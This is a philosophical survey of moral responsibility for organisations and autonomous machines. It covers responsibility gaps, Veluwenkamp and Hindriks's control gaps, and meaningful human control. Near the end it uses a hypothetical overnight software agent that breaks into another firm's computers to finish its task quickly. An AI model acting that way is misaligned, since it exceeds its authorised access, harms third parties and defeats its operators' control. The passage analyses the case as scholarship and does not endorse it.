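Michael McKenna argues that blame expresses emotions such as resentment to someone who can understand them, and that organisations cannot understand them because they have no emotions. Haksar's *Collectives and moral agency* (1998) adds that a collective such as the International Monetary Fund cannot deserve to suffer, because it has no experiences. If a court fines a company, the cost falls on shareholders, employees or customers, who may have done nothing wrong.

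Hindriks concedes that organisations feel nothing. In the 2018 article, he credits them with "quasi-emotions", states that function like emotions but are not felt. A company can register criticism, recognise that it did wrong and change its policies. Hindriks and De Haan add that an organisation may not need emotions of its own, since its moral understanding depends on members who have them. In a separate paper, De Haan objects to the assumption that groups must meet the exact conditions of the best theory of individual responsibility.

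These replies work if blaming a company means judging that it did wrong and demanding that it change, but not if blame implies that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, because quasi-emotions involve no suffering. In *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, Hormio (2024) avoids part of the dispute by denying that responsibility requires moral agency. In Hormio's view, people can fittingly praise or blame governments and companies because these bodies maintain and express moral positions of their own.

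## Autonomous machines: from responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish an artificial agent's operators, who contribute directly to what it does, from its enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make its action possible. "Artificial" here means made by humans, so the term covers companies as well as machines. A company has both operators and enablers, so when it does harm, an inquiry can at least question the people who carried out its decisions. An autonomous machine decides and acts without human oversight or intervention, so it has only enablers. The enablers of a fully self-driving car, for example, are usually far away when it hits somebody.

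In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame for what they do. Blame normally requires control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. A learning machine's behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict, so Matthias thought that its designers, owners and users may have too little control to deserve blame. Blaming the machine seems to make little sense. Matthias nevertheless held that society could not do without such machines, whereas Robert Sparrow concluded in 2007 that armies might have to give up autonomous weapons.

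In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) proposed that regulators should allow autonomous machines in high-stakes settings only if engineers build them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to someone else. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that there is a responsibility gap. In their 2023 paper, they argue that harm caused by these machines is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. In their 2024 paper, they make the stronger claim that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent.

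### The incoherence argument

The argument runs as follows, and its first two lines together make up their definition of a responsibility gap:

1. Blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did.
2. No human being can be blamed for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
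6. So 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

Line 3 is true by stipulation, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use "fitting" in a sense that implies a reason. This is close to ordinary usage: if a joke told at a funeral is funny, mourners have some reason to laugh, even though they may also have good reason not to. A critic could still call a victim's resentment fitting in a looser sense, if the harm makes it understandable before anyone has found a culprit. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* addresses the problem by examining how victims can make sense of what happened to them.

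Line 4 applies the principle "reason implies can", which the philosopher Bart Streumer defended in 2007. The principle is plausible, since nobody today has a reason to prevent the First World War, however good that would have been. But it is open to dispute, because a debtor who has gambled away the money due on Friday still seems to have a reason to pay on Friday. A defender can answer that the debtor now has a reason only to apologise and make amends.

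The word "can" raises a bigger difficulty. People often blame the innocent, so in the ordinary sense it is always possible to blame someone. Line 2 is plausible only if it means that no human being *deserves* the blame, but "reason implies can" is about which actions are possible, not about what people deserve. A shorter argument avoids this problem. Blame is fitting only if it has a target who deserves it, so if nobody deserves blame for a harm, no fitting blame is missing.

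The argument also shifts from "no human being" to "no one". If a company is a moral agent, blame may fit the company even though every member has an excuse, and Hindriks thinks this happened with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. That case meets both conditions of the definition, so taken literally, the definition implies that some responsibility gaps exist. Earlier in the paper, however, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow that blaming the organisation would close such a gap, so their argument depends on the stronger claim that nobody at all is open to blame. This makes no difference for machines as long as they are not moral agents.

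The incoherence argument does not apply to some other definitions of a responsibility gap. List worries that the humans involved may together bear less responsibility than a person would have borne for doing the same thing. Johannes Himmelreich's definition is similar: a minimal agent does something for which no one is responsible, but for which a human being would have been. Neither definition requires blame to be fitting in the actual case, so neither is contradictory. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge in a footnote that a gap may also be a matter of degree. Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a ship that sinks on an approved but riskier route after routine, sloppy maintenance. Crew members die, and on traditional accounts no individual or combination of people is fully responsible for that much harm. The incoherence argument does not show that such cases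 are impossible, so Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have to argue against them using their explanation of why people see gaps where there are none.

### Why gaps seem to exist

Something terrible can happen without anyone being to blame, though people easily conclude otherwise. Some harms are accidents, and someone who did wrong may still have an excuse.

Other harms are indirectly somebody's fault. Drunk drivers may be unable to steer properly, but they are still to blame for getting into the car. The person at fault can also be someone who didn't directly cause the harm, such as a saboteur who tampers with another person's car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a factory where the safety officers and facility managers fail to put safety measures in place, and a worker is then injured by a mechanical failure. The staff who run the plant have an excuse, because those measures were not their job.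 The officers and managers are to blame, even if they were far away at the time.

The same reasoning applies to the fear that responsibility gaps give people a way to escape blame. Pettit raised this fear about organisations, and an expert committee on human rights raised it about technology companies. Anyone who arranges for a machine to do harm in order to avoid blame is to blame for arranging it. This reply works well against deliberate schemes, but it is harder to apply to a company that prefers not to find out what its product does, because blame then depends on what the company ought to have known.

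Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to using human adults as the standard. Sparrow pointed out that a soldier who did what an autonomous weapon might do would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a small child, whom nobody blames. This is a better comparison, but it does not remove the problem. Adults keep guns away from small children, and if a child did shoot someone, people would ask who left the gun within reach. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call it an accident if everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something terrible, but that case, the one that worried Matthias, remains in dispute.

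### Control gaps

They think the real danger is that some agents have too little control for what they do. They define a control gap as a case where an agent's actual causal control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or "emulate". Causal control is the power to bring things about, and moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The 2023 paper called moral control "guidance control", a term from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The word "emulate" covers machines that have no moral control but can be built by engineers to behave as if they did.

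Human beings can have control gaps too. A drunk driver is worse at noticing reasons to brake and slower to act on them, so he has a control gap from the start of the journey, whether or not he crashes. If a sober and careful driver has an accident because the sun was in her eyes, she is not to blame, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that the risk she posed was acceptable, however tragic the result. They generalise from these cases that an agent has a control gap if and only if it poses a morally unacceptable risk to others. The acceptable level of risk can be lower for machines than for people, because people may forgive flaws that are part of being human without forgiving similar flaws in a machine.

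The fact that no one is to blame for a harm does not show that the risk was acceptable. A driver with undiagnosed epilepsy may have no reason to suspect it and so be blameless for a crash, but anyone who knew of the condition would want that driver off the road.

Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist at dusk. If the engineers neglected to test it in poor light, the car had a control gap from its first day on the road. The engineers are directly to blame for the neglect and indirectly for the injury. If the car met a demanding standard and the cyclist swerved out too late for any vehicle to stop, the car is like the sober driver, and nobody is to blame. But if the crash came from a dangerous fault that no reasonable test would have revealed, the risk was unacceptable, so there was a control gap even though the engineers did nothing wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a control gap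 in an artificial agent is due to a failure by its enablers, which does not fit this case. They could give up that claim and keep their definition of a control gap, which would still identify what needs fixing when nobody is at fault.

They do not say how much risk is acceptable. Without an independent answer, people who disagree about whether a carmaker was negligent will also disagree about whether its cars have a control gap.

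### The duty to close them

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue for a duty of moral control, which is a duty to prevent or close control gaps because they expose others to excessive risk. It is a second-order duty to make sure that an agent can meet its other obligations. Moral agents have this duty with regard to their own conduct, and enablers have it with regard to the artificial agents they make or regulate. Enablers can fail in this duty even if no accident happens.

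Two of the four ways to fulfil the duty increase the control that the agent has or emulates, and the other two reduce the control it needs.

The most ambitious option is to make the artificial agent a full moral agent, or to ensure that it remains one. This is a realistic aim for organisations, but few if any machines come close to full moral agency.

A second way is to give people meaningful human control over the machine. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain that having a human present is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but hardly controls it. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts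 around it. Under the "tracing" condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. They wanted to reduce unreasonable risks and keep responsibility from being lost. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks adopt the idea for control gaps and apply it to semi-autonomous machines, such as drones that navigate alone but do not set their own goals, because these still have operators who can step in.

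The other two ways are safety engineering and social control. Safety engineering uses barriers that can prevent an accident or limit the damage. A building firm might fit helmets with electronic tags that sensors check at the entrance to a dangerous area, and a bank might use software that caps the financial risks its staff can take. Social control changes the circumstances in which the agent operates. Regulators can keep drones away from built-up areas, for example, or require a security firm to certify an online casino.

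List's proposal looks narrower by comparison. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that if a machine's legal representatives can take responsibility for it, the problem was never serious, since nobody doubts that those representatives are moral agents. They add that naming someone to take responsibility does not reduce the shortfall in control. This second objection is too dismissive, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

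In 2024 they wrote that fully autonomous machines that work well across many areas were "rare if not non-existent", and most of their examples of machines are cars, drones and weapons. Software agents that work for hours unsupervised come closer to full autonomy. Suppose a company leaves one to finish a routine task overnight, and it breaks into another firm's computers because that is the quickest way. There is a control gap because the agent was able to break in and had nothing that worked like a moral reason not to. The definition of a control gap does not settle how to divide the blame between the developer and the company that used the agent, or whether the employee who set the task counts as an operator.

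### Control gaps in organisations

Hindriks applied the idea to organisations in "The moral failures of collective agents: Responsibility voids and control gaps", dated April 2025 on the University of Groningen's research portal. The 2024 paper, which cites the manuscript for its definition of a control gap, gives examples. A company may grow so fast that its management structure becomes outdated. Bad management may leave staff short of supplies or under too much pressure, so that they make mistakes. The staff have an excuse because they could not remove the obstacle, but the managers who allowed it may not have one.

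This changes the debate about Copp's and Pettit's cases, where the organisation seems to be to blame because no member is. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest looking first at the enablers. If the operators all have excuses, a likely reason is that somebody designed or ran the organisation badly, and that person may be to blame. The remedies also apply to organisations. In a company, meaningful human control can mean arranging roles so that a warning reaches someone who can act on it.

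Companies make most machines, so in practice the two halves of the theory often apply to the same cases. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap for AI reduces either to the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a harm, or to collective agency. If a car crashes because of dozens of tiny oversights at one manufacturer, each engineer may have an excuse, but on Hindriks's view the manufacturer can still be to blame. It is less clear who is to blame when the oversights are spread across several suppliers and a regulator, because those bodies do not form a single agent.

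### Replies and revisions

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that a low level of risk does not make every remaining harm an accident. They argue that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average gets no "moral discount" and is still responsible for a moral wrong. They propose instead that users lend a machine their own right to act freely and answer for how the machine uses that right. In a footnote, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that they never said a machine is acceptable once it makes fewer mistakes than humans, since the standard for machines may be higher.

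That corrects a misreading but does not fully answer the example, which would apply however strict the threshold was. A better reply is that low overall risk does not settle who is to blame for a particular crash. The careful employee is to blame for a negligent mistake but not for an unavoidable one, and a carmaker with an excellent record can still be to blame for a crash that resulted from a skipped test. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could accept this, but they would have to stop treating blameworthy enablers as proof of a control gap.

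Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also report Ann-Katrien Oimann's objection that technical solutions of this kind treat responsibility as a question of causation and leave out the moral problem that nobody can identify a responsible individual. The 2024 paper thanks Oimann for feedback but does not answer the objection by name. The objection describes their view unfairly, because acceptable risk is a moral standard and the duty to meet it falls on people. In *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024), Oimann and Tollon themselves conclude that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

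Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, agree that technology has created no gap, but their reasons cast doubt on the idea of indirect blame. In one example, a spam filter catches an email with a child's positive HIV test, the parents never see it, and the child dies untreated. Developers start a neural network from random numbers and train it on random batches of data, and the result is too complex to understand. Søgaard and Stamatiou infer that nobody can separate the network's foreseeable errors from its unforeseeable ones, and that developers are therefore responsible for all of them or for none. They see no special gap for machines because they think the same is true of human actions.

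If these critics are right, nobody can single out the negligent engineers whom Hindriks and Veluwenkamp want to blame. But the critics count an event as foreseeable only if most people would give it a high probability. By that measure even a drunk driver's crash is unforeseeable, since any one drunk journey will probably end safely. The developers of a spam filter cannot know which message it will lose, but they can measure how many it loses and expect some of those to be important, which is all the foresight an account based on risk requires.

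Veluwenkamp, who wrote the 2024 paper with Hindriks, made the latest revision in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025). It calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and divides it in two. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame, while a control misalignment is a problem with how control is distributed. The 2024 paper had recommended doing without the notion of a responsibility gap, and had set aside the difficulty of finding the culprit as shallower than the problem the term was meant to capture. Veluwenkamp now keeps the term for that difficulty, which is the one accident investigators and courts usually face.
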